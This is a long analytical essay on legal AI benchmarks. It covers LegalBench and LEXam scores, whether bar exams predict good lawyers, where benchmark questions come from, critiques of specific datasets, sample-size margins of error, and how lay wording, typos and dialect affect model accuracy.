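On October 13, 2026, Vals AI had LegalBench scores for 151 models. Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. Only 1.6 points separated first place from tenth, and 93 models scored at least 80%. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 82.21%, so the best score has risen about six points in two years of rapid progress.

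That leaves at most 11.4 points for models to gain. The real room for improvement is probably smaller, because some questions, like the one about notice, have a disputable reference answer that a good model will sometimes miss. The ranking has also become a poor guide to which model is more capable in general. GPT 5.2 scores more than three points below the older GPT 5, and Grok 4.7 scores almost two points below Grok 4.6. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes models across the field nearing the maximum score within months on tests that were meant to stay difficult for years.

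LEXam's 16-option questions leave more room for improvement. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from the winter of 2025–26, have the highest published scores, at about 52.5%, or 49% after correcting for guessing. A newer model may well have scored higher since.

Scores are lower still when a system has to produce legal work instead of choosing an answer. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) tests whether AI agents can complete legal tasks using documents, spreadsheets and other files. On November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led with a pass rate of 27.08%, although it had scored 88.30% on LegalBench. The tasks are long and are the kind done in a law office, so the 27% isn't an estimate of how well the model would advise a tenant. But it shows that a model can score near the top of the scale at classifying legal text and still fail most of the legal work it attempts.

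### Do bar exam results predict good lawyers?

People trust exam scores partly because they assume that high scorers become better lawyers. In *Putting the Bar to the Test*, Scott, Goggin and colleagues tested this assumption in Nevada by combining recently admitted lawyers' bar exam results with a survey of those lawyers and ratings of their effectiveness by supervisors, peers and judges.

Nevada Lawyer (2023), the state bar's magazine, reports that the multiple-choice scores had a "negligible, although positive" relationship with the ratings. The written parts did no better overall, although they correlated modestly with judges' ratings. The magazine concludes that Nevada was wrong to rely on the exam.

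That conclusion goes further than the data. Everyone in the study had passed the exam, because only people who became lawyers could be rated on their courtroom work. The study can therefore compare people who passed narrowly with people who passed easily, but it can't show how those who failed would have done. The exam could be a reasonable minimum standard and still be useless for ranking everyone above it. One of the researchers, David Faigman, had also criticized the format before the study began, according to UC Law SF, the San Francisco law school where he works. His earlier criticism is no reason to dismiss the figures, but ratings by colleagues leave a lot of room for interpretation.

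Merritt, Curcio and Kaufman argue in *Enhancing the Validity and Fairness of Lawyer Licensing* that a two-day written exam can't test whether someone can investigate facts or counsel clients, roughly stages 1 and 4 of the consultation.

Evidence that the exam barely predicts how good a human lawyer is doesn't by itself show that it predicts even less about a model. Some differences between people and models do make the score a weaker sign of ability in a model. A person who passes has usually spent years at law school and a lifetime talking to other people, so the examiners can assume that the candidate knows what it means to be told to leave by Friday. Abilities that usually go together in people don't always go together in a model, as GPT-4's uneven results on the two halves of the exam showed. Martínez adds that people sit the exam without books, while a model has trained on so much text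 that it is effectively sitting an open-book exam.

Exam scores might, however, predict the quality of advice better for models than for the Nevada lawyers. Those lawyers had all passed the bar exam, whereas models' scores on the LegalBench leaderboard range from 33% to almost 89%. A test that can't distinguish between qualified lawyers might still distinguish a very weak model from a competent one. Testing this would require comparing models' exam rankings with their consultation rankings.

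### The case for multiple choice

The GPT-4 dispute also shows that multiple-choice scores are easy to check, because an answer key settles each question. Martínez ran the multiple-choice questions 50 times and got 75.6%, against the 75.7% that Katz and colleagues had reported. The essay score, by contrast, depends on who marked the essays and how. LEXam's open questions had the same problem even with careful marking. Three legally trained experts each spent about ten hours marking the same 50 answers, and their marks differed by an average of almost two points out of ten.

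Multiple-choice tests are also cheap to run. Claude Fable 5 used about 1,500 tokens, the fragments of text that AI companies charge for, on each LegalBench question, which costs less than eight cents at its listed prices. Gemini 4 Argon's attempts at the HLAB tasks cost $10.55 each and took about half an hour. A developer can run a multiple-choice test after every change to an assistant and see the same day whether the new version misses questions the old one got right.

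A fixed set of questions also lets researchers track progress over time. Katz and colleagues gave the same bar exam questions to a series of OpenAI models, and accuracy rose from 34.2% for an early GPT-3 model to 75.7% for GPT-4. Such comparisons are valid only if the questions were not in the models' training text, and the researchers had to ask OpenAI to check whether the bar exam questions were.

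Multiple-choice tests work best as a minimum standard. An assistant that can't pick the right conclusion from a list, given the facts and the issue, is unlikely to reach it from a tenant's one-line message. Anyone setting such a standard should check the score for each subject, because an average can hide a serious weakness. GPT-4's worst subject on the bar exam was civil procedure, the rules on how a case moves through the courts. It scored 61.1%, or 48% after correcting for guessing. Human candidates also found the subject hard, averaging 59%, but procedural errors were the most harmful kind in Hagan's study. For an assistant that will advise tenants, a pass mark in housing law and court procedure matters more than a high average over 162 tasks. The questions should have enough options that an assistant can't pass with partial knowledge.

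## Where benchmark questions come from

Retrieval and multiple-choice scores depend on questions that someone wrote, chose or edited, and a better test format would not change that. Papers often call their questions "real-world", which can mean that a tenant typed them or only that a lawyer wrote them with tenants in mind.

### Five things to check

A paper's section on data, its appendix or the dataset's download page will usually answer these questions:

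1. Who asked? It may be a person with the problem, a lawyer imagining one, or a language model. It also matters where they asked, because people write differently in a search box and on a forum.
2. Who edited? Editors may correct the spelling, remove names, cut a story down to its legal point, or write a new question on the same subject.
3. What did the builders discard? Compare the number of questions collected with the number kept, and look for the reason.
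4. Which law applies? The law behind the reference answer should be the asker's own.
5. How old are the questions and answers? Models are more likely to have met old questions in training, and old answers may rely on repealed law.

Editing a post can do harm by adding facts. Suppose a tenant writes "my landlord says i have to be out by friday. can he do that?" and an editor turns it into "Can a landlord evict a tenant without notice?" The new version reads better, but the tenant never said whether the landlord had sent written notice. Discarding posts can be just as harmful. If the benchmark's builders drop every post that a lawyer couldn't answer outright, they will drop this one and keep posts from tenants who mentioned how much rent they owed.

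Some datasets start from real questions but end up mostly in lawyers' words. *LexRAG* (2025), a Chinese benchmark of consultation conversations, started with questions from consultation platforms, and 11 legal experts then wrote the conversations. *LegalMALR* (2026) uses 118 queries on Chinese law. Sixty came from users of a commercial platform's statute search, and legal researchers wrote another 30 to imitate colloquial, ambiguous questions. *LegalMALR* also removed "malformed" inputs from the user queries, which could well include a frightened person's half-finished sentence.

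Cases can also be selected before researchers see them. *LeCoDe* (2025) draws on legal consultations that lawyers live-streamed on Douyin, a Chinese short-video platform. The lawyers picked the cases, and they probably preferred ones that would make a good story for their audience.

Ni, Cheng and Yang (2024), in *Pre-training, Fine-tuning and Re-ranking*, report that 15 lawyers provided answers to questions from a Chinese law forum, for a total of 549,668 question-answer pairs. That is over 36,000 answers per lawyer, or about 3,000 hours each at five minutes an answer. The lawyers seem more likely to have checked or selected many of the answers than to have written them all.

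### Testing a criticism of LegalQA and LLeQA

Lu and colleagues distinguish legal question answering from legal consultation. They describe the first as using short, standardised questions from exams and statutes, each with one correct answer, and the second as using long, informal questions from forums that may have several acceptable answers. They criticise two datasets, LegalQA and LLeQA, for focusing on statute retrieval or synthetic questions and answers, and for lacking realism and linguistic diversity. Their dataset, JurisCQAD, has over 43,000 questions from Chinese consultation forums.

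At least four datasets are called LegalQA, so it takes some work to find out which one Lu and colleagues mean. They cite *Legal Question-Answering in the Indian Context* (Nigam, Mishra and colleagues, 2023), which never uses the name. *Evaluating AI for Law* (Bhambhoria, Dahan and colleagues, 2024) and *Answer Retrieval in Legal Community Question Answering* (Askari, Yang and colleagues, 2024) each use it for their own dataset. *AILA* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) tests a question-answering system on a Chinese dataset that is also called LegalQA.

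| Dataset | Size | Who asked | Who answered | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigam and colleagues | 50 questions | Users of the Indian forum VidhiKarya | Lawyers on the forum | Indian criminal law |
| Bhambhoria and colleagues | Over 2,000 questions | Users of the legal advice forum on Reddit | Law students, for the researchers | Canadian law, even for American problems |
| Askari and colleagues | 9,846 questions, 33,670 answers | Users of Avvo, an American legal website | Lawyers on the site | Bankruptcy in California |
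| Huang and colleagues | 139,468 question-answer pairs | Users of a Chinese legal forum | Licensed lawyers on the forum | Chinese law |

All four datasets use questions from real people, so "synthetic" is wrong whichever one Lu and colleagues had in mind. "Statute retrieval" doesn't fit the one they cite either, because Nigam and colleagues' systems first searched statutes, judgments and articles, then wrote an answer. The researchers compared that answer with the forum lawyer's, and legal experts rated it from 1 to 5. A fairer objection is that the set has only 50 questions, all on criminal law. It leaves out problems such as eviction, and 50 questions can't cover much variety of language.

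Discarding posts can be harmless, as in Askari and colleagues' dataset. They found 50 pairs of posts that overlapped by more than 90%, kept the longer post of each pair and moved the other's answers to it. Two bigger concerns are the age of the questions, which date from 2008 to 2021, and the definition of the best answer. The best answer is either the one the asker found most helpful or one that at least three lawyers endorsed, and an asker without legal training may prefer a reassuring answer to a correct one.

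### American tenants under Canadian law

The Reddit dataset easily passes the first check but fails the fourth. Bhambhoria and colleagues work in Canada, and their law students know Canadian law, so the researchers told them to treat American questions as if they had come up in Canada. The students skipped questions where this was impossible, such as those about specific gun laws.

In one of the printed examples, a tenant's lease ended at the end of April and required notice by March 31, but the property manager asked for notice by March 1. The tenant wanted to know whether they could keep to the later date. According to the reference answer, a tenant in Ontario must give at least 60 days' notice before the lease ends, which here means by March 1, as the manager asked. That would be bad advice for a tenant in an American state where the deadline in the lease applies.

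It would also distort the scores. Bhambhoria and colleagues had GPT-4 check whether each system's answer disagreed with the reference answer. An assistant that correctly told this tenant to rely on the lease would disagree with the reference answer and lose the mark.

*Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions* (Li, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2024) prints the same link, to a web page about pet custody, as the source for the answers to two questions. The link fits one question, which is about a family dog, but not the other. The mix-up may be only in the paper. Reading thirty random questions from the data, with their answers and sources, would be a quick way to check.

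Li and colleagues released 323 test questions from this LegalQA, drawn from posts made between January 2021 and October 2022. They found that models did worst on civil rights and real estate, and suggest this is because those questions were the most specific and personal. Another possible cause is that tenancy rules differ a lot between places, so an answer that is right under the asker's local law is especially likely to contradict an Ontario reference answer.

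### What survives of the criticism

The criticism fits LLeQA better. Its questions are ones Belgians commonly ask, but the non-profit Droits Quotidiens worded them for its website. Louis and colleagues report that 78.5% of them begin with the French for "can", "how", "what" or "must". A typical example is "How can I end my student lease?" The printed examples contain no dates, grievances, spelling mistakes or stories. So LLeQA covers realistic subjects, but its wording is unrealistic and lacks diversity. But Lu and colleagues are wrong to group it with synthetic question sets. Jurists wrote the answers, and systems tested on it have to write full answers as well as retrieve articles.

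Questions in Lu and colleagues' own dataset, JurisCQAD, average 15.14 tokens, which doesn't match their description of real consultations as long and complex. Questions in LLeQA average 15 words, and the tenant's message has 14. Chinese tokens and French words aren't the same unit, but questions this short leave little room for a story in either dataset.

Short questions can be realistic. The questions collected from legal websites for *DeliLaw* (2024), a Chinese legal advice system, were relatively short. Length seems to depend on the site. In Louis and colleagues' comparison of datasets, the average question has 144 words in one English forum dataset and 32 in a Chinese one. A buyer therefore can't judge from a question's length whether it is realistic.

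JurisCQAD does well on some of the five checks. Its questions were asked by forum users, and all date from after China's Civil Code took effect in 2021. Lu and colleagues illustrate why dates matter with a parent who asks whether a 2011 drunk-driving incident will affect a child's application to an aviation school. Drunk driving became a crime in China on May 1, 2011, so the answer depends on whether the incident happened before that date.

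The dataset also has problems. A language model helped write the good answers and wrote all the deliberately flawed ones, so the answers are partly synthetic even though the questions are not. Everyone who checked the answers was on the research team. The paper also gives the total as 43,126 in one place, but the dataset's three parts add up to 43,515. The difference is under 1% and probably harmless, but the published statistics may describe two versions of the dataset.

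Lu and colleagues also overstate how rare such data are. They say Chinese legal AI has an acute lack of realistic data, but Huang and colleagues had collected real Chinese questions by 2020, and Ni and colleagues had far more by 2024. Such data also exist outside China. The survey *Natural Language Processing for the Legal Domain* (2024) describes 21,538 questions from lay people, with lawyers' answers based on specific paragraphs of German law.

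The general distinction holds for exam-based tests such as COLIEE and JEC-QA, whose questions supply the facts and allow only one answer. It holds partly for LLeQA but not for the dataset that Lu and colleagues cite as LegalQA.

### Choosing a source for a new test

Every source of benchmark questions has weaknesses. The table covers exams, forums, legal-aid intake (what clients say when they first contact a legal-aid office) and chat logs. It also includes court judgments and generated questions because both are common in recent benchmarks.

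| Source | Whose words | Who or what is missing | Privacy | Risk that a model has trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | Examiners | Clients who leave out a fact | No problem | High, often with the answers |
| Public forums | Askers | People who don't post | Public, but details can identify the asker | High, often with the replies |
| Court judgments | Judges | People who never went to court | Public in many countries, often with names | High |
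| Legal-aid intake | Clients, sometimes as staff noted them down | People who don't qualify or never reach the office | Confidential | Low |
| Chat logs | Users writing to a machine | People who don't use the product | Confidential | Low, unless the operator trains on its logs |
| Generated questions | A language model | Real askers | No problem | Low for new questions, high for the law they come from |

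Exam and forum questions do end up in models' training data. The training data for *InternLM-Law* (2024), an open Chinese legal model, included 20,000 items from the exam dataset JEC-QA, 20,000 consultations from the legal website hualv.com, and another 500,000 consultations scraped from the web. Training on such material is legitimate, but someone who builds a new test from the same exams or forums will find it hard to show that a model hasn't seen the questions. For forum posts, the simplest precaution is to use only those written after the model's training data ends.

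Court judgments give a tester a full set of established facts. *DLawBench* (2026) builds 461 consultation cases from Chinese and American court records, with an average of 12 facts per case, and excludes private intake data. This solves the privacy problem but skews the sample. A tenant who gives in and moves out before a court rules leaves no judgment, so a test built from judgments omits the people who most needed early advice.

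Shi and colleagues compiled 850 cases from edited judgments, consultation records, and complex cases from leading law firms. Legal experts spent an average of three hours on each case, or about 2,550 hours in total. Realistic material takes a lot of expert time to prepare, even when the cases themselves are free.

Legal-aid intake is probably the closest match to the tenant's situation, because the clients are real and staff can ask for whatever they left out. Intake records are also the hardest to share. A Korean dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, lists 10,037 rows of counselling cases from the national legal-aid corporation. Another 2,587 rows, from the corporation's online counselling service, are marked private, although the compiler gathered all the data by crawling web pages.

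Removing personal details from intake records or chat logs can make a question unanswerable. If an editor deletes the name of a tenant's city, for example, the text may no longer show which country's law applies. Replacing the city with another under the same law avoids this.

Generated questions cost little to produce and raise no privacy problem. *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) introduces ClaimRAG-LAW. GPT-4 generated its questions and reference answers from the EU's data protection regulation in English and Luxembourg's civil code in French, and one legal expert reviewed them. Das and colleagues wanted questions for lay people as well as professionals, but only 55 of the 317 are in the voice of an ordinary citizen. Another 106 are for public officials and 156 for legal experts. The paper's discussion of the results mentions 394 questions,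 so it is unclear which set the scores cover.

Generated questions can also overstate how well keyword search works. On the English part of ClaimRAG-LAW, keyword search retrieved text that supported 82% to 86% of the points in the reference answers, compared with 65% to 67% for dense retrieval. Das and colleagues suggest that matching words suits legal terminology. GPT-4 may also have reused words from the regulation when it wrote the questions, which someone who has never read the law can't do.

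Das and colleagues point out a second problem, which is that GPT-4 was also one of the models tested and may have an advantage on questions it wrote. They add that synthetic questions may not capture the variety of real ones. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) uses answers prepared by experts for generated questions on Canadian case law. This helps reduce the advantage in answering but does not address the wording of the questions.

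Testers can collect questions in people's own words without using anyone's private problem. According to *Exploring the State of the Art in Legal QA Systems* (2023), the builders of PrivacyQA, a dataset about the privacy policies of mobile apps, showed people each app's name, description and screenshots but not its policy. People then asked what they wanted to know, and legal experts looked for the answers in the policy. Similarly, a tester could show volunteers a landlord's letter and a rent account, without the law, and ask what they would type to an adviser. The volunteers wouldn't be as worried as a real tenant, but the wording would be their own and the tester would know all the facts of the case.

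The best benchmark for an assistant that advises tenants consists mainly of recent intake messages or chat logs, kept private and used with the clients' consent. Volunteers' questions can fill gaps, and generated questions are useful for situations that rarely come up. Exam questions belong in a separate test of legal knowledge.

### How many questions a test needs

A score is an estimate based on a sample. Another sample from the same source would give a somewhat different score, even if the system stayed the same. For a test that marks each answer right or wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is

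margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 60% on 300 questions, the square root is √(0.6 × 0.4/300), or 0.0283, and the margin is 5.5 percentage points. The system's true accuracy on questions of this kind is probably between 54.5% and 65.5%.

For a subgroup of 30 questions, the same 60% has a margin of 17.5 points, or a range of 42.5% to 77.5%. Subgroups this small are common. Li and colleagues' 323 test questions include about 30 on corporate law (9.2%) and about 17 on civil rights (5.2%). With 17 questions, the margin at 60% would be 23 points, so their finding that models struggle most with civil rights could easily be chance. LLeQA's test set has 83 questions on housing but only nine on work and three on immigration, so it is far more useful to someone choosing an assistant for tenants than for employees.

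Comparing two systems is a little easier if both answer the same questions, because only the questions where their results differ matter. Suppose system A scores 60% and system B scores 65% on the same 300 questions. If only A is right on 15 questions and only B is right on 30, the margin of error on the five-point difference is about 4.3 points, so B is probably better. If each system had answered a different set of 300 questions, the margin of error would have been about 7.7 points, and the difference could have been luck.

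Several versions of the same case provide less evidence than the same number of separate cases. *DLawBench* combines each of its 461 cases with four styles of client, which makes 1,844 possible conversations. A system that misunderstands the law in one case may fail all four conversations, so a margin of error that treats all 1,844 as independent would be too small.

The formula also assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users ask. Adding posts from the same forum would shrink the margin of error but still leave out tenants who never post, so Ni and colleagues' half a million pairs don't protect against a biased source.

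A tester needs about 93 housing questions to measure accuracy on them to within 10 points when the score is near 60%. In a sample with the same mix as Li and colleagues' data, where real estate makes up 21.4%, that would take about 435 questions. The tester can use fewer by collecting extra housing questions and reporting their score separately. A tester who cares mainly about tenants and is limited to 300 questions could make 200 of them about housing, which would reduce the margin of error on the housing score to 6.8 points.

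## How ordinary wording changes the result

A benchmark built from real questions can still miss how people ask them, because builders often edit the questions first. *LexRubric* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for open-ended legal tasks, started with more than 50,000 queries from real users and kept 622 for its consultation part. It filtered them on criteria including completeness and answerability, and rewrote unclear queries that raised a valuable legal point. The rewriting kept the legal problem the same, but a system tested on the rewritten query doesn't have to work out what the unclear original meant.

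### Measuring variety in wording

"Linguistic diversity" covers at least five things, and a tester can measure each one separately.

| Part of the wording | What to measure | Tenancy example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The share of the question's content words that also appear in the right article | "Kicked out" instead of "end a tenancy" |
| Length and order | The number of words, and how far into the message the decisive fact comes | The unpaid rent comes up after six lines about a broken boiler |
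| Spelling | Misspelled words per 100 words | "my landlrod says" |
| Dialect | The score on the same questions in each dialect | "He's putting me out" |
| Language | The score on the same questions in each language | A Polish speaker asks in Polish about a flat in England |

Content words are the ones that carry meaning, unlike "the" or "can". A tester can also measure how repetitive a set of questions is. Most questions in LLeQA, for example, start with one of four words, so adding more questions like these wouldn't add much variety.

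Several of these features usually appear in the same message, but each needs a different fix. For example, a spell checker will correct "landlrod" but won't change "kicked out" to "end a tenancy".

### When the message and the law share no words

The earlier retrieval query has seven content words, and five of them ("notice", "landlord", "give", "end" and "tenancy") appear in article 12. The tenant's message has three content words, "landlord", "says" and "friday", and only "landlord" appears in article 12. None of the three appears in article 14, which determines the outcome if the rent is two months overdue.

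Keyword search would therefore give article 14 a score of zero. If the tenant had written "he's chucking me out friday, can he?", article 12 would score zero too. An article listing the court's opening hours as Monday to Friday would rank above both because it contains the word "Friday".

*The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (Sapru, 2026) measured this effect with questions about American welfare benefits. Sapru wrote 25 questions in two versions, one in the language of government agencies and one in everyday words such as "food stamps" or "my heat is about to get shut off". Both versions of a question had the same correct passage or passages in a collection of 51. On average, the agency versions shared 63% of their content words with the correct passage, compared with 11% for the everyday versions.

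Keyword search put a correct passage in the first five results for all 25 agency versions but only 11 (44%) of the everyday ones. That is a poor result for a collection of only 51 passages, where five picked at random would include any given passage about 10% of the time. It would probably be worse in a collection of tens of thousands of articles.

In 14 pairs only one version succeeded, and each time it was the agency version. If wording made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one that succeeded, and the chance of all 14 pairs favoring the same version would be 2 × 0.5¹⁴, or about one in 8,000.

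The cause of the gap is therefore fairly clear, but its size is less certain because one person wrote both versions of the questions and decided how plain to make the everyday ones. Sapru also tried a simple remedy, a list that adds official terms to everyday ones (for example, it adds "supplemental nutrition assistance program" to "food stamps"). This raised the everyday score from 44% to 80%. The list and the everyday questions came from the same process, so Sapru treats 80% as an upper limit.

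All three search methods in the study depend on matching words, and Sapru leaves open whether dense retrieval would close the gap.

### STARD and CSAID

*STARD* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2024) has 1,543 queries from Chinese legal consultations, and systems search 55,348 articles for the relevant ones. The average query has 1.76 relevant articles, and 843 queries have only one.

The queries are closer to ordinary speech than exam questions are, but they aren't raw messages. The legal team "creates" them from a government legal advice website, and they average 27.3 words. One printed example asks whether disclosing a patient's medical case information is an invasion of privacy, which is more like a lawyer's summary than a patient's complaint. Two annotators from law schools labelled each query, and the team dropped any on which the two disagreed. That makes the labels more reliable but probably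 removes some of the most ambiguous questions.

| System | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 | Recall at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 33.5 | 39.4 | 64.9 |
| Chinese RoBERTa, a general language model | 32.2 | 39.1 | 66.3 |
| SAILER, a model trained on legal documents | 23.3 | 30.5 | 56.7 |
| RoBERTa trained on formal criminal judgments | 8.9 | 12.7 | 32.8 |
| Dense model trained on questions that GPT-4 wrote from the articles | 43.8 | 51.7 | 79.8 |
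| RoBERTa trained on STARD's own queries | 52.1 | 60.6 | 90.7 |

Training on formal judgments made RoBERTa perform much worse than no legal training. Su and colleagues take this as a sign that lay queries differ greatly from formal ones. Wording may well be part of the reason, but the judgments also covered only criminal law, so the subject differed too. Training on questions GPT-4 wrote helped a good deal, which is encouraging for anyone who can't afford to label thousands of real queries.

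Newer models do much better. *LegalMALR* reports that a general-purpose search system built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, without further legal training, had a recall at 10 of 75.8% on STARD's 309 test queries. The paper's own system reached 82.0%. It uses a language model to rewrite the query in several legal phrasings, searches with each one, and uses a larger model to rank the results.

Rewriting the queries seems to have added little on STARD. Recall was already 81.0% when the larger model ranked the results of a single search with the original query. The comparison is rough because that model ranked lists of different lengths in the two set-ups. STARD has also been public since 2024, so its queries may be in newer models' training data.

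*LegalMALR* introduces CSAID, a set of 118 queries that is meant to be harder. It contains 60 queries from real users, 30 from legal researchers, and 28 searches that users had reported as failures in an existing product. One query asks whether someone who ate a protected animal while starving can be punished. It seems to be about wildlife law, but the answer depends on the defence of necessity, which the query never mentions. CSAID also includes specialists' language as well as lay language. For example, one query asks about a "back-to-back clause", builders' jargon for a contract term that makes one payment depend on another.

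From STARD to CSAID, the Qwen3 system's recall at 10 fell to 60.3%, but its mean reciprocal rank rose from 67.4 to 87.2. This is probably largely because CSAID has an average of 7.16 relevant articles per query, which makes it easy to rank one of them at the top but hard to find them all. We therefore can't tell from these scores how much ambiguous wording hurts retrieval.

The 28 failed searches also make CSAID harder than everyday use, especially for systems similar to the one that failed. CSAID is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but its scores don't estimate how often users will get what they need. Rewriting the query seems to help more on CSAID than on STARD. Recall on CSAID was 68.4% with rewriting and 63.3% without it, though with only 118 queries the difference could partly be luck.

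STARD and CSAID have only one version of each query. When a system misses an article, neither dataset can show whether the system would have found it if a lawyer had worded the query.

### Lou and Shin's upper and lower bounds

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks measure an upper bound on how well a model can help the public, because someone with legal training has already put the facts in order, cut the irrelevant ones and made the issue clear. Lou and Shin call this work lawyering. People who represent themselves have to do it on their own, so the help they get is closer to a lower bound, which benchmarks don't measure.

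The first of the argument's two premises is that people without lawyers write differently from lawyers. Lou and Shin cite a survey of American federal judges and court clerks, who complained of filings that were hard to read, left out important facts or buried them in a long story. They also cite an experiment in which lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts on a mock court website. Retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the lay people's claims lower overall.

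Lou and Shin's second premise is that language models do worse on long, incomplete or misspelled input. They support it with studies from outside law and add that the gap could widen as models improve. One study they cite found that extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer unanswerable questions.

Lou and Shin's main point is right, and it matters for many people because about three quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. They go too far, though, when they write that every legal benchmark they know of uses questions a lawyer has prepared. That is true of the three they name, including LegalBench and LEXam, but *TUSI* uses clients' own long accounts, and Bhambhoria and colleagues use posts from Reddit.

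"Bound" is also too strong. Some lay claims in the court website experiment were better than some of the lawyers' claims, and a tenant may mention a detail that a lawyer would have wrongly left out. The claim about a widening gap is speculative, since stronger models may also get better at understanding muddled messages.

### Typos and scenery

To illustrate the argument, Lou and Shin gave 100 English four-option questions from LEXam to three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. They compared accuracy on the clean questions with accuracy on three kinds of altered version:

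- Typos every two, three or four words. Each typo deleted a letter, swapped two letters or replaced one with its neighbour on the keyboard.
- A block of 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before the question, and another after it.
- Two scenery sentences between each sentence of the question and between the answer options.

Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the three models changed under every kind of alteration. Adding more typos didn't always lower accuracy. Lou and Shin show the results only in charts and call the experiment "far from definitive evidence".

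On a 100-question test, chance differences are easy to mistake for an effect of wording. Suppose a model gets 15 questions right only in the clean version and 8 right only in the altered version. Its accuracy drops 7 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 9 points. Changes in the ranking of three models with similar scores are even weaker evidence of an effect.

The typos are also unrealistic. Lou and Shin print an example that is supposed to have one typo every four words, but nearly half of its words contain one. Some typos produce a different real word, as when "please" becomes "lease", which could mislead a system in a tenancy question, or "on demand" becomes "no demand".

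A more serious limitation is that the altered questions, unlike the tenant's message, still contain legal vocabulary, all the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. The experiment therefore tests the effect of bad typing and irrelevant sentences, but not of everyday vocabulary or missing facts.

Studies outside law also support the change in ranking. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models identify what a user wants from a short request. The model that was most accurate on clean text lost nearly nine times as much accuracy from typos as a later model of the same size and family. Writing everything in lower case, as the tenant does, had no measurable effect.

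Evidence conflicts on whether larger models are more robust. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a study of French text, found that larger models kept more of their accuracy when the errors were heavy. *LANTERN* (2026) found that the effect depends on the model and the dataset, and that larger models aren't always more robust.

Two legal studies from 2026 come closer to testing how models handle a client's rambling story. For *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) generated 9,765 problems about which property a bankrupt person may keep, and a program worked out the correct answers. Across 13 models, accuracy dropped sharply when the problems needed longer reasoning or contained statements meant to confuse. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which includes GPT-5.2 in its comparisons, reports that existing models often change their conclusions in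 criminal cases after legally irrelevant changes.

These results suggest that newer models still have this problem. But none of the studies gave the strongest models of late 2026 the same legal problem in both a lawyer's words and a lay user's words. Typos probably matter little for those models. Everyday vocabulary and buried facts are more likely to cause trouble, so they deserve most of a tester's effort.

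### Dialect and language

Evidence on dialect comes mainly from outside law. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) used shopping questions, such as what to consider when buying running shoes. Results differed significantly by dialect, and by the combination of dialect and formality. Legal datasets often can't support such a test. For example, *Parameter Efficient Fine Tuning Llama 3.1 for Answering Arabic Legal Questions* (2026) uses questions on Jordanian law written mainly in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and leaves dialects to future work.

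*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) tests three freely available models on 120 questions about data protection law, each in matched Arabic and English versions. Half the questions are about the EU's regulation and half are about Saudi Arabia's law.

| Model | Questions in English | Questions in Arabic | EU law | Saudi law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 63% | 58% | 89% | 29% |
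| GPT-OSS-120B | 55% | 64% | 91% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 65% | 93% | 46% |

The language of the question made a small difference, not always in the same direction, while the country whose law it concerned made a very large one. Asking in English therefore wouldn't help a user with a Saudi legal problem much. Alrajeh collected only 372 of 720 planned answers, and just 55 from Gemini, because of limits on free use, so the results by language are rough. The questions were also formal, and Alrajeh notes that colloquial ones might give different results.

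*BhashaBench V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) found that models did better in English than in Hindi on Indian exam questions in every subject, including law. But the test had 52,494 English questions and 21,672 Hindi ones, so the two sets weren't translations of each other, and the Hindi questions may have been harder.

Once a buyer knows that a test covers the right country's law, the next step is to test the assistant in the languages its users write in. This matters most for small models. Fan and colleagues found that smaller models' weaker German often made their answers incoherent.

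### Building matched pairs

A matched pair presents the same problem twice, once in a lawyer's words and once in a lay user's, with the same facts and the same reference answer. Here is one for the tenancy problem:

> A landlord gave written notice on Monday ending a tenancy on Friday. The tenant is one month in arrears. May the landlord end the tenancy on Friday?

> my landlord put a letter through the door monday saying i have to be out by friday. im a month behind with the rent cos they cut my hours. can he do that?

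The answer to both questions is no, because the landlord must give 60 days' notice and one month's arrears isn't enough for the exception in article 14. If a system answers only the first one correctly, the wording is probably the cause.

Ideally, lay people write the lay versions. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of consultations on civil cases, eight law students and eight students from other subjects read the claims and facts of real cases for two minutes each. The researchers then hid the material, and the students wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the claimant.

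The two groups wrote messages of similar length, averaging 174 tokens for the law students and 158 for the others, but the law students included 86.6% of the details that experts considered important, compared with 68.1% for the others. The messages therefore differ in content as well as wording. To measure the effect of wording alone, a tester should check each lay message against the list of facts and ask the writer to add any missing ones in their own words. The original messages are still useful for testing how a system handles missing facts. Students probably write more clearly than many people facing eviction, so testers should also recruit more widely.

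If the score drops on the lay versions, the tester can find out why by changing one thing at a time, such as replacing "kicked out" with "evicted" or moving the mention of unpaid rent to the first sentence.

A third version tests whether the system responds to the facts. If the tenant writes "im two months behind", article 14 applies and the correct answer changes. Chen and colleagues measure how often a system gives the same answer after an irrelevant change, and how often its answer changes after a relevant one. A system that always answers no would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second. The second measure counts any new answer as a success, even a wrong one, so the tester should also check each answer against the reference.

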